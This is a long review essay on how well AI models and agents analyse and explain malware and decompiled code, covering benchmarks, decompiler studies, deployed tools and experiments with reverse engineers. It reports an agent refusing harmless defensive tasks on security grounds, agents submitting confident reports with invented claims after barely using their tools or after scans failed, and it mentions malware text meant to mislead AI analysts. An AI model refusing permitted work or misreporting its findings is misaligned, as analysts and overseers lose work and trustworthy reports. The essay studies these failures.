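The malware tasks are the most relevant part. The team wrote a harmless Linux program in four programming languages that imitates six common malware behaviours, such as encrypting files and restarting after removal. The agent has to write a clean-up tool. A grader then infects a test machine, runs the tool, and gives a point for each behaviour that the tool permanently removes without damaging harmless files. Names and locations change with each infection, so the tool has to be based on how the program works.

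The table covers four of the five models that the companies tested without safeguards or spending limits. The malware figures are averages over the four languages in Spence and colleagues' results.

| Model | All 262 versions, one attempt | 64 malware versions, one attempt | 64 malware versions, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 84% | 100% |
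| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 20% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 54% | 8% | 28% |

Sol and Mythos did badly on malware, which their overall scores don't show. Astra and Opus 5.5 did about as well on malware as on everything else, which is a very large advance. But the 64 pieces of malware are all versions of four programs with the same six behaviours, so they are much weaker evidence than 64 unrelated ones would be.

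Part of the difficulty was also in understanding the assignment. The Anthropic models received one extra sentence about how the grader would judge the clean-up. Without it, Opus 5.5 solved 76.3% of all versions instead of 82.1%. If the whole difference came from the malware tasks, which make up about a quarter of the set, the extra sentence raised the model's success rate on them by about 24 percentage points.

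A working clean-up tool is better evidence of understanding than a high BERTScore, because the agent must have found out what the program changed. A plausible description of some other program would earn no credit. But the grading doesn't assess any explanation, and a tool could remove every trace of an infection without showing whether any passwords had been sent from the computer.

### Four attempts and one grader

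The scores for four attempts are less useful to a reader than they look, because an analyst who receives conflicting accounts of a program still has to work out which is true. Astra succeeded on all four attempts for 191 versions, failed on all four for two, and gave both right and wrong answers for the other 69. The private grader could identify the right answers, but an analyst has no such grader, and Spence and colleagues did not test whether the model could do so itself.

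In a separate test with the usual customer safeguards on, Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 versions. This was mostly because it refused the others on security grounds, although none of the tasks involved attacking anything. It solved 149, or 82% of those 181 and 57% of the full set. At launch, OpenAI said it planned to relax the safeguards for malware analysis and other defensive work through a programme called Daybreak.

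The two kinds of test are easy to confuse. OpenAI's comparison table lists Claude Opus 5 at 12.5% on SRE-Bench, next to 88.0% for Astra and 55.9% for Sol. The 12.5% matches the result Spence and colleagues report for Opus 5 when it ran with safeguards and limits on time and steps. Under those conditions, Sol solved 31.5% of the versions it attempted. Astra's 88.0% is more fairly compared with Opus 5.5's 82.1%, which is only 5.9 percentage points lower.

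Older benchmarks give different results because their programs are tiny. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) uses exercises in which the agent must work out the password, key or file that a program will accept. It includes 12 programs generated from 17 to 54 lines of source code each, and eight more from public collections.

| Model | Generated programs solved, of 12 | Public programs solved, of 8 |
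|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 5 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 solved 92% of the generated programs with five minutes for each. On SRE-Bench, with up to six hours, it solved 10 of 262 versions, or 3.8%. Success rates on short exercises are therefore a very poor guide to how well a model will handle a program of ordinary size.

CrackMeBench contains no malware, and David and Gervais deliberately ignore explanations when scoring. For some tasks, the agent must write a script that produces a valid key for any username, and the grader tests it on usernames the agent has not seen. A model that has understood one example but not the rule will fail, however convincing its explanation. This is a very effective way to catch confidently wrong answers, but a model that solved the puzzle and explained it badly would still get full marks.

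### Where agents go wrong

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much an agent had understood before it succeeded or failed. They gave nine models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking contests. Each puzzle is a program that hides a short string, called a flag, which the model must recover. The best model, Opus 4.7, solved 62% of the puzzles, and the worst solved 45%.

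The researchers divided the work into stages and checked which stages each run reached. They used simple rules to identify the practical stages, such as building a program to compute the answer. An LLM judge decided whether the agent had shown understanding. The researchers required the judge to quote evidence from the run and did not tell it whether the agent had found the flag. The table covers the harder set of 61 puzzles.

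| Stage | Runs that found the flag | Runs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the branches that control the program | 54% | 54% |
| Recognised the main algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Stated the conditions for a correct input | 49% | 19% |
| Built a program to find the answer | 81% | 54% |

In most failed runs, the agents worked out the program's outline but not what the important code did. They reread the same code and repeated commands, whereas agents in successful runs more often moved on to writing a script. An explanation drawn from a failed run could describe the program's structure accurately but be wrong about its purpose.

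According to the judge, about half of the successful runs found the flag without ever stating the conditions that a correct input had to meet. The judge was somewhat strict. A human expert agreed with 53 of 60 of its decisions about understanding, and in six of the seven disagreements the expert gave credit where the judge had not. But strictness can hardly account for half the successful runs. On the easier set of 27 puzzles, agents recognised the main algorithm in 95% of failed runs and 77% of successful ones. Finding the flag is therefore an unreliable sign that an agent could explain the program, and an agent that fails may still have understood some of it.

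Some correct answers may come partly from memorization. Given only the descriptions of the easier puzzles, Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for two of the 27 (7.4%). No model did this on the harder set. The researchers also renamed the harder puzzles and reran the ones each model had solved. GPT-5 failed 30% of the puzzles it had previously solved, and Opus 4.7 failed about 8%. However, the researchers did not rerun the unchanged puzzles for comparison, and agents often fail on a second attempt at a task they have solved once, as Astra's mixed results on SRE-Bench show.

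Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that these models had reached the limit of their competence, because more money, more rounds or a stronger instruction to persist turned only 10% to 15% of failures into successes. That probably holds for the increases they tried, but raising the spending limit from $3 to $5 per puzzle is a modest change. On SRE-Bench, setting GPT-5.6 Sol to reason at maximum instead of medium effort raised its success rate from 5.8% to 55.8%, so a model that fails with one budget may succeed with a much larger one.

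Real malware can also be stranger than the samples in benchmarks. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* describes fast16, a sabotage program whose purpose becomes clear only when an analyst considers several components together. One component looks like a rootkit, software that hides other software, but it contains 101 rules for altering programs. The researcher Vitaly Kamluk reported that five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, failed to work out fast16's purpose and at best concluded that it was a rootkit.

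This example covers only one program, and the models are older than Astra. But it shows how an answer like "rootkit" could satisfy a reader and still mislead them. A manager would ask the security team to find out what the program was hiding, and nobody would think to check whether it had changed the results of the company's other software.

### Clean code that does something else

An agent that works from decompiled code inherits that code's mistakes. Ghidra's mistakes and gaps are often visible. For example, when it cannot determine a variable's data type, it prints a placeholder such as undefined4. Newer decompilers use language models to replace such placeholders and produce tidy code that a programmer might have written.

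Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, tested whether the reconstructed code still behaved like the original. Benchmarks for decompilers usually compile the reconstructed function and try it on a few inputs. This study instead ran both the original and the reconstruction on a large set of generated inputs and compared the results. Of 12,133 reconstructions that had passed every test supplied with them, 4.9% (about 600) behaved differently from the original on at least one of the new inputs. Most of these gave a different result without crashing, so nothing would have alerted the user.

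One of the functions finds a position in an area divided into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. SK2Decompile, a model-based decompiler, produced a reconstruction that mixed up the width of the narrower band with the width of the others. The reconstruction passed all ten supplied tests, none of which reached the narrower band. For one new input, the original returns the position (12, 6) and the reconstruction returns (8, −2).

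The problem was worse on 291 functions from real software libraries.

| Decompiler | Output that compiled | Output that matched the original on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra alone | 75% | 74% |
| Ghidra, rewritten by LLM4Decompile | 90% | 62% |
| Hex-Rays alone | 81% | 78% |
| Hex-Rays, rewritten by GLM-5.2 | 80% | 71% |

LLM4Decompile, a model trained for this task, made more of Ghidra's code usable but less of it correct. Liu and colleagues traced many of the differences to names, data types and calls that the models invented to fill gaps. Reconstructions with an invention behaved differently from the original 53% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. Longer and more difficult functions may lead to both inventions and errors, but the gap remained when the researchers compared functions of similar length.

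The functions did not come from malware, and most of the systems were specialised models much weaker than Astra. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, did less damage than LLM4Decompile. Still, the results show a weakness in checking explanations against code. If a model has rewritten the code first, an explanation can match every line of it and be false about the program. An analyst who sees undefined4 knows that something is missing, but has no reason to doubt a sensible-looking name that a model has put in its place. A non-specialist who reads a summary of the tidied code is even less likely to notice that anything was missing.

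### Questions about sandbox reports

Front-line analysts see sandbox reports more often than decompiled code. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could interpret these reports. The team, from Meta and CrowdStrike, ran Windows malware in CrowdStrike's sandbox and prepared 609 multiple-choice questions about the results. A language model drafted the questions, and security experts checked and edited every one.

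The models answered between 23% and 34% of the questions correctly in the latest published scores, while guessing would have scored about 0.6%. The team corrected these scores in October 2025 after Microsoft staff found a bug. Reasoning at length before answering did not help models as much as it does in mathematics or programming. The tests finished before GPT-5 and Claude 4 came out, and given the progress on SRE-Bench since then, current models would very probably do better.

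The scoring is also strict, because a question can have several right options and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and no others. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get the whole question right only 35% of the time. A score of 34% therefore means that these models' readings of the reports were seldom complete, although far fewer than two-thirds of their individual judgements may have been wrong. Incomplete readings are still a problem, since a missed behaviour can matter as much to an analyst as an invented one.

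Deason and colleagues found that shortening the reports barely affected the scores. This suggests that tools such as MaLAware, which trim the report first, lose little by doing so, at least for the kinds of question in this benchmark.

CyberSOCEval tests whether a model can interpret recorded behaviour, which any explanation requires, but the model only picks from options and writes nothing for a reader. SRE-Bench and CrackMeBench grade models on producing a working result, and Liu and colleagues compare the behaviour of two pieces of code. Reveree comes closest to testing explanation because its judge looks for stated understanding in the agent's notes, but the agent wrote those notes for its own use. None of the five measures whether a model can tell a non-expert, such as a lawyer, clearly what happened without alarming them needlessly.

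### What deployed tools give the reader

VirusTotal launched Code Insight in April 2023. It adds a language model's English description of a submitted file to the file's page, next to the antivirus labels. At first it covered only some PowerShell scripts, and VirusTotal has since added other file types. According to VirusTotal, the model works from the file's contents without access to the antivirus verdicts, so its description can serve as something like a second opinion.

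In September 2025, VirusTotal published a case in which Code Insight identified a malicious file that no antivirus product had flagged. The file was an SVG image, a format that can contain scripts as well as graphics. Code Insight explained that it displayed a fake website of the Colombian justice system and delivered a malicious download. A search of other descriptions then found 44 such files that the antivirus products had missed. An employee can also act on an explanation like "a fake court website that gets you to download malware." But VirusTotal chose this case because it went well, so it doesn't show how often the descriptions are wrong.

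Microsoft has published error rates for Project Ire, a prototype announced in August 2025. Ire is an agent that uses decompilers and other tools to decide, without human help, whether a file is malicious. It records the evidence behind its verdict and writes a report that a security specialist can review. A separate step checks the report's claims against that evidence. In one example Microsoft released, Ire wrongly described a function as a defence against debugging, and this step marked the claim as unsupported.

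The error rates are Microsoft's own and concern the verdicts.

| Test | Share of flagged files that were malicious | Share of malicious files flagged | Share of harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set of Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had not classified | 89% | 26% | 4% |

The rates in the second row imply that roughly 2,200 of the 4,000 files were malicious. Ire would have flagged about 580 of them and missed about 1,640, while wrongly flagging about 70 harmless files. A warning from Ire therefore deserved to be taken seriously, but the absence of one was very weak evidence that a file was safe, because about half of the unflagged files were malicious. These files were unusually difficult, and Ire has had more than a year to improve. Even so, a manager who read "not identified as malicious" in such a report could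 easily have taken it as reassurance.

Microsoft did not report how many statements in Ire's reports were false, and OpenAI does not report how many were false in Astra's accounts of malware. OpenAI does report that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, but that comparison does not measure how accurately Astra describes malware.

Other tools connect a general-purpose agent to software that specialists already use. *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026) lists add-ons that let an agent read code in Ghidra, query logs of a Windows program's activity, or collect details from a debugger. The analyst decides what the agent writes for the reader, from a comment on one function to a draft of the whole report.

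### What the analyst should check and own

Zeltser, who created a widely used set of malware analysis tools called REMnux, published this guidance in September 2026. It divides the work as follows.

| Task | When the agent leads | When the analyst leads |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the work | Agent | Analyst |
| Running tools | Agent | Both |
| Interpreting the output | Agent | Both |
| Verifying findings | Analyst | Analyst |
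| Owning the conclusions | Analyst | Analyst |

A person remains responsible for the last two rows, however much the agent does. This is a practitioner's advice, not an experimental result, but much of it fits the errors researchers have found. Zeltser recommends describing the file in neutral terms, because the agent may adopt whatever verdict the wording implies. GPT-4 seems to have done this when Fujii and Yamagishi asked it to focus on the suspicious parts. Zeltser also suggests hiding earlier reports from the agent, because it might repeat their conclusions as its own.

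For each important claim, the analyst should ask the agent which tool output supports it, and then confirm that this output appears in the log. The analyst should also check what kind of evidence it is, because a fluent report can use the same sentence, such as "The program steals passwords," whether the evidence is weak or strong. The word "password" somewhere in the file is weak evidence for that claim. Code that could read saved passwords is stronger, and a record of the program reading them is stronger still.

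Some of the checks concern the tools. An agent may report that a scan found nothing when the scan crashed or timed out. It may copy a web address from a tool's help text and list it as one the malware contacts. It may treat packing as proof of malice. When a claim turns out to be wrong, such as a name the agent gave a function early on, Zeltser advises rechecking every conclusion that relied on it.

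Some malware contains text meant to mislead AI analysis, so the agent itself belongs in an isolated lab with only the connections it needs.

A front-line analyst can check some of an agent's work without reading code. Confirming that a scan finished, or that an address came from the file and not from a help page, takes patience more than expertise. But Zeltser also tells analysts to learn assembly, the language in which disassembled code is shown, so that they can judge the agent's findings, and to confirm each important claim by a second method. Someone who cannot do that has to pass the claim to a reverse engineer or act on it unverified. A company that buys an agent because it has no reverse engineer will have to find one elsewhere or act on unverified claims.

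## Controlled experiments with reverse engineers

An analyst can confirm every claim in an explanation and still learn little from it. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give a model's output to only some participants, then compare how well the two groups understand the same program. Fujii and Yamagishi gave explanations to all six of their analysts, so their trial could not show whether the explanations helped. Basque and colleagues made the comparison with 48 reverse engineers, in a paper that won an award at the security conference NDSS in 2026.

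### What practitioners used models for

Basque and colleagues began with an online survey of 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About 43% were students, and most of the others worked in industry or research. The team recruited respondents mainly through personal and professional contacts, so the sample may not represent the field.

About two-thirds of respondents said the models were useful only some of the time. Around a quarter were more positive, and fewer than one in ten found the models unhelpful. The most common use, reported by 64%, was summarizing a function. Respondents liked how the models explained decompiled code and recognized well-known algorithms. They complained of wrong answers that wasted their time, generic or superficial explanations, and poor results on large or deliberately obscured code.

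### How the experiment measured understanding

The 48 participants in the experiment came from this group. Half called themselves experts and averaged six years of reverse engineering, while the rest called themselves novices and averaged two.

Each participant worked on two programs written for the study in the style of hacking-contest puzzles. RPC is a server that accepts commands over a network, and Secrets is an encrypted file manager. Each has 26 functions, fewer than 500 lines of code, and weaknesses that let an ordinary user read a file meant for the administrator. Participants had to explain in writing how someone could read that file.

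Participants worked in IDA Pro, a commercial disassembler and decompiler, and could not run the programs. Each had a language model for one of the two programs, chosen at random. For that program, they could right-click on a function and ask for a summary, better names or a list of security flaws, or type questions into a chat window. The default model was GPT-4o, and the alternatives were GPT-4o-Mini, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro. All date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than current models. The team recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 requests to the models.

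Two researchers graded each of the 96 written explanations from 0 to 8. For Secrets, a participant earned a point for each of seven facts, such as that the program can encrypt files, that it turns passwords into keys in a weak way, or that it uses the encryption method AES. A fully correct solution earned the eighth point. The graders worked separately and agreed on 753 of 768 points. The main measure was the understanding rate:

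understanding rate = points earned / minutes spent

This measure favours speed. Someone who earns two points and gives up after 20 minutes has a rate of 0.10 points per minute, while someone who earns six points in 75 minutes has a rate of 0.08. The faster result might suit an alert desk with a long queue, but a lawyer who has to report an incident would want the higher score.

### Novices gained and experts hardly did

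With a model's help, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, an increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. The paper also gives 0.06 as the novices' rate without help, but that figure seems to combine sessions with and without help, because the scores printed beside it match the averages for all sessions. Basque and colleagues do not report how much of the gain came from higher scores and how much from shorter times.

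Participants' rates varied widely around the average. In the sessions with help, the ten best participants averaged 0.17 points a minute and the ten worst 0.02. Novices made up five of the ten best and nine of the ten worst, so the models did not bring every novice up to an expert's level. If the five novices at the top averaged the same rate as the top ten, they contributed about half of the novices' combined rate.

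The experts' average rate rose only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. Basque and colleagues also found no significant difference between novices with help and experts, and they describe the novices as reaching expert levels. That conclusion is too strong for a study with 24 people in each group. In *Humans vs. Machines*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) point out that a test for differences cannot show that two groups are the same.

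### Familiar algorithms and unfamiliar code

The models were most useful for code that follows a published standard. In their conference slides, Basque and colleagues show a function called sub_2609, about 20 lines of code that shift, add and combine numbers. The model's one-sentence summary identifies it as decryption with TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm, so a reverse engineer who trusts the summary can move on.

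Experts with a model spent less time on four functions of this kind, working up to 2.4 times faster. But they took at least three times as long on two functions whose logic was specific to the program. EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, suggests that experts often spent the time they saved on the unfamiliar code. The summaries of that code may also have confused them, and the timings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

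The models' suggested names followed a similar pattern. For 13 functions that implement known algorithms, the models' names were right 85% of the time and the participants' own names 66%. For 37 other functions, the models were right 57% of the time and the participants 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. An analyst can look up what a standard algorithm does, but the models had no advantage in naming the functions that hold a program's own logic, which usually shows whom the program targets and what it takes.

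Participants who named more functions and variables themselves tended to understand more. Names that a model inserted had no such link, although they greatly increased the total number of names and comments. Participants also tended to understand more quickly when they read a model's summary and then named the function themselves. Basque and colleagues suspect that choosing a name forces people to decide what the code does. That is plausible, but people who already understand a function will also find it easier to name.

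*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) offers some support from ordinary programming. Its 35 participants looked for changes the researchers had planted in code. They found 88.5% of the changes in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen.

The ten best users also made fewer requests per function, an average of 1.7 compared with 3.4 for the bottom ten. Nine of the ten best usually asked all their questions on their first visit to a function. Repeated questions may be a sign that someone is stuck, so this doesn't prove that asking early works better.

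### Three invented flaws

Three participants wrongly reported that RPC contained a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory. Each had asked a model to look for vulnerabilities and spent more than twice the average time on the function it flagged as vulnerable. According to the slides, all three then submitted an incorrect solution early.

The slides describe this as three detected hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. That figure is a poor estimate of how often the models were wrong, because a false statement was counted only if it appeared in someone's written solution. One expert mentioned a false report of a different kind of memory flaw, which is not among the three. Participants asked the models for vulnerabilities only 34 times, so even three false reports amount to 9% of those requests. One novice concluded, "I was better off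 searching for the vulnerability myself."

Twenty of the 96 write-ups contained some misunderstanding, ten written with a model's help and ten without. Mistakes were therefore no more common overall with a model's help, though people who had it made one kind of mistake that nobody made alone. EURECOM's summary overstates the harm by attributing false leads in about 20% of sessions to the models, since half of the write-ups behind that figure came from people who had no model.

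### Novices who could read the code

The novices in Basque and colleagues' study were beginners only by the standards of reverse engineers. All had used language models for this work before, and some had taken courses in malware analysis. If a summary described a function as decryption, they could open the function and check whether that made sense. A manager or home user could not do this check and would not have understood most of the facts that earned points.

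Neither program was malware, and both were small and free of packing and the other obstacles that malware authors use. Participants had to find weaknesses in a program, whereas a malware analyst has to find out what a program does to its victims. The 98% gain therefore shows that models from 2024 could help trained beginners with short, readable programs. It does not show how much a lawyer would learn from a summary of a sandbox report, and experiments with people outside security use different tasks.

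### Helpful names in the wrong places

*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) assigned help at random, whereas Basque and colleagues let people choose when to ask for it. The 40 participants, including 30 students and nine professionals, read four short functions from widely used open-source software. For each function, they were randomly given either plain decompiled code or the same code with names and data types supplied by DIRTY, a 2022 model trained for that purpose. They then answered two questions about each function, such as what value a variable would have at a certain line.

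The names made no measurable difference to how many answers were right. People who had them took an average of 26 seconds longer per question, though this could be due to chance. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect. If two-thirds of the answers about plain code were right, the results would be compatible with anything from about 54% to 74% being right for the code with added names.

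A good name can mislead readers when it is attached to the wrong input, as happened with a function that works through a tree of data and applies a second function at each point. Its three inputs are the tree, the second function and some extra data. DIRTY produced a suitable label for the second function but put it on the extra data. Nearly half of those who read DIRTY's version matched the inputs incorrectly, while almost everyone who read the plain code matched them correctly.

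Participants who answered correctly said they had looked at how the code used each input, even where that contradicted the label. Those who answered incorrectly said they had relied on the labels, and one described the names as "very intuitive." Across all the functions, participants who answered incorrectly rated DIRTY's data types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did.

DIRTY's labels sometimes helped. More participants gave correct answers about a function that joins two file paths when DIRTY had labelled one input as text. But reverse engineers gain little from labels they have to check, and readers who cannot check them can be misled, like the participants who trusted the swapped labels.

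### What a similarity score can predict

Researchers normally judge tools like DIRTY by how closely the generated names match the original programmer's. Yang and colleagues compared several such scores with their participants' answers. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A useful score should correlate positively with correct answers and negatively with time, since easier code should take less time to understand.

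| Measure of similarity to the original names | Correlation with correct answers | Correlation with time taken |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, based on shared word sequences | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| Jaccard, based on shared fragments | −0.22 | 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.23 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Ratings by 12 programmers, variable names only | −0.12 | 0.26 |

None of the measures rises with both correct answers and speed. BERTScore does best, but it is only weakly linked to correct answers and not linked to speed. Names closer to the originals by Jaccard score went with more mistakes and slower work.

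These results don't establish that good names confuse people. The experiment used only four functions, so each automatic score had at most four values to compare with the answers. If DIRTY happened to do well on the hardest function, a high score would coincide with slow, incorrect answers because the function was difficult, whatever the effect of the names. BERTScore's better result has the same limitation. Yang and colleagues summarize their findings as no correlation between the scores and comprehension, but their table has significant correlations in both directions. It is safer to conclude that the scores did not reliably predict comprehension.

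This matters for projects such as MaLAware and MalGPT, which researchers evaluated mainly by how closely their text matched a reference. Yang and colleagues studied variable names rather than paragraphs, so their results do not directly test those scores. But anyone who ranks malware explanations by BERTScore assumes that readers understand more as the score rises. That assumption did not hold in the simpler case of variable names, and the researchers who rely on it have not tested it with readers.

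### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Yang and colleagues' participants strongly preferred DIRTY's variable names to the decompiler's own, although the names did not measurably help them. They had no clear preference about data types. On one function, which converts numbers, participants given DIRTY's version answered more accurately and reached correct answers faster, but many of them complained that its data types hindered them.

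Of Basque and colleagues' 48 participants, 44 agreed that the model helped them understand functions faster. At least 20 of the 24 experts must have agreed, although experts as a group showed no significant gain. They may have been thinking of the familiar algorithms, where they did save time, and overlooked the extra time they spent elsewhere. Of the 48, 34 also said they were more confident of their solution with a model, although three participants confidently reported a flaw that wasn't there.

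Votes are still a common way to evaluate these tools. In *ALT4Decompile* (2025), 12 participants compared four versions of decompiled code and voted for the one that best helped them understand the function. They could see the original source code, so they already knew what the function did. Their votes may show which version resembles the original or looks tidy, but not whether someone without the source would understand it. The least experienced group favoured the new tool most, while professionals rated it lower.

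Checking a similarity score against people's ratings, as Lu and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem. If text gets a high score and high ratings for sounding right, a fluent mistake will get both too.

A comprehension test needs questions with known answers that people have to work out from the explanation. For the program on the employee's laptop, the questions could be whether a restart removes it and whether it sent any passwords to another computer. Someone could find the explanation clear and professional and still get both wrong.

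### Students and a harmless piece of malware

The experiment in *REx86* (Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) was closer to malware analysis. The researchers wrote a harmless Windows program that imitates malware designed to frame its victim. The scenario is set in an invented country where references to small mammals are illegal, and the program plants squirrel pictures, web addresses and a manifesto on the computer. Students near the end of a university course on malware had three hours to work out the program's purpose.

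One group had only the disassembled and decompiled program. A second group also had comments from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, and a window to chat with it. The third had the same kind of help from REx86, which the team made by training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B further on assembly code. Both models can run on a good gaming computer, so an organisation can use them without sending the malware elsewhere.

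| Group | Students who found the purpose |
|---|---|
| No model | 33% |
| Original small model | 31% |
| REx86 | 53% |

The percentages correspond to three of nine students, five of 16 and eight of 15. The REx86 group did best, but groups this small often differ by chance. If REx86 made no difference, a standard one-sided test gives about a 30% chance of a lead over the unaided group at least this large. The paper reports this probability as 0.916, apparently from the wrong tail of the test. The researchers also excluded 17 students who had done badly on earlier assignments, so they could not see how weaker beginners would cope.

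On average, the students who used REx86 agreed that it helped them understand individual lines, and they rated it significantly higher for this than the other group rated the original model. But both groups leaned towards disagreeing that their model had helped them understand what the malware did overall. Non-specialists need help with that overall purpose and have no use for the individual lines.

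### The same two programs with newer models

Doria and colleagues gave Basque and colleagues' two programs to nine models working alone as agents. Like the people, the agents used IDA Pro and did not run the programs. The table shows average scores on the seven checkpoints for some of the models.

| Who did the work | RPC, of 7 | Secrets, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
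| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The three strongest models did about as well as the ten best people, and took around 11 minutes per program. The people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets. Doria and colleagues chose the ten from all 48 participants by understanding rate, so some of the ten had probably had help from an older model.

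Basque and colleagues' result for experts therefore seems dated, because a model that understands a program better than most experts can offer them more than GPT-4o could. But Doria and colleagues tested the agents alone, so their results don't show how much an expert would gain from working with one, or whether a novice would notice its mistakes.

The comparison also favours the agents in some respects. The programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen them. The programs are tiny, and the related model GPT-5.5 did far worse on the larger programs in Spence and colleagues' tests. GPT-5.1 did the grading, although it agreed with human graders on 94.5% of 200 sampled decisions.

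The agent scored zero in 17 runs. In 12 of these, all with openly available models, it used the analysis tools no more than twice but still submitted a full report containing invented claims. A reverse engineer could see from the log that the agent had barely looked at the program, but someone who received only the report could not.

### Security analysts and suspicious emails

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Microsoft in which front-line analysts judged emails instead of malware. The trial tested a Microsoft agent that prioritises emails reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into giving up passwords or opening something harmful) and explains its verdict on each.

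Analysts with the agent correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. If that means the share of correct verdicts rose by 77%, the unaided analysts were right at most 56% of the time, so the emails must have been difficult or the analysts rushed. Both the ordering and the explanations contributed to the efficiency gain.

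This is better evidence than a rating, because Bono measured what analysts decided. But Microsoft was testing its own product. Analysts can also read an email themselves, which gives them some protection against a bad explanation, whereas few could check an explanation of decompiled code that way. Bono also reports that analysts did not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts. Accepting a false "harmless" verdict could be more dangerous than accepting a false malicious one, since the harmful email would stay in someone's inbox.

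## What readers say they need, and why the output often misses it

The reverse engineers in these experiments all had to work out what a program does. In ordinary work, what people want from an account of malware depends on what they have to do next. Interviews and records of use show fairly well what security staff want. There is less evidence about executives, and most of it is official advice on how to write for them.

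### Malware analysts want things they can search for

*An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 professional malware analysts from 18 companies. The interviews took place in 2020, so they describe the job before ChatGPT. The researchers identified a main objective for 20 of the analysts. Eight wanted to find a program's malicious behaviour, seven tracked attackers' methods from one attack to the next, two sorted files into families, two wrote reports, and one blocked known malware.

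Nearly all of this work depends on specific details. Nineteen of the 20 analysts collected traces of the program's activity on the computer or the network, 16 collected IP addresses, and ten collected file hashes. MaLAware removes the hashes from a sandbox report before passing the report to its model, so the ten analysts who collected hashes would have to go back to the original report for them.

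Readers also need to know which behaviour is normal. One analyst warned that a sandbox report mixes the malware's activity with ordinary Windows and Adobe behaviour, which "can trick people a lot". Readers need to know how long the program ran, too. Fifteen of the analysts usually ran a file for less than five minutes, and a program that waits an hour before acting will do nothing in that time. MaLAware's first script also deletes the length of the run, so its summary cannot include a warning that the run may have been too short.

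The analysts' reports went to customers and other security teams, and ranged from quick triage to exhaustive accounts. One report writer said some readers want a full list of the malware's capabilities, such as recording keystrokes or taking screenshots. An executive with that list would still not know whether the malware had done any of these things on the company's computers.

### Security analysts ask what a command does

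The best record of what front-line staff ask comes from eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) sorted 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% were about commands, and a typical query was "what does [x] do". Another 22% were requests for help with writing or editing text, and 11% were about code, scripts or search patterns. Questions about files and malware were a separate, smaller category.

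*Collaborative Intelligence* (Lochner and Keplinger, 2025) used software to group ten months of similar queries by topic and found that about 40% were attempts to understand complicated strings of text. It appears to have used the same company's records, so the two studies should count as one source. But security staff already had this need in interviews for *Ask Me Anything* (2017), where their questions included "What does this alert type mean?"

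The eSentire analysts wanted quick answers. Their queries averaged 25 words, and GPT-4's replies averaged 161. Many queries had no follow-up, and three-quarters of the conversations that continued had only two or three queries. The function summaries from the Hitachi trial would take at least an hour and a half to read, which would be too long for analysts working this way.

According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, the study showed that analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions. But the records are weak evidence of a preference. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and the analysts were not allowed to give it confidential information. They may have rarely asked it for verdicts because they knew it could not give good ones. Singh and colleagues also did not grade the replies, so the records don't show whether the answers helped.

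*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Many wanted a model to give its reasoning and sources so that they could check its answers. Others doubted that this would protect them, because a model can cite sources wrongly or reason soundly towards a false conclusion.

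Many also complained of generic answers, as did the reverse engineers in Basque and colleagues' survey. One manager's model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because a large encrypted transfer at night looks like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. The sandbox user's warning about Windows and Adobe concerned the same problem. Both cases required a comparison with normal activity, which the suspicious record alone did not contain.

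These are practitioners' impressions, and some are now out of date. Participants called untangling deliberately obscured code an "unsolvable problem" for language models. The interviews began in January 2025, and agents have since worked through many of the protected programs in SRE-Bench.

### Advice on writing for executives

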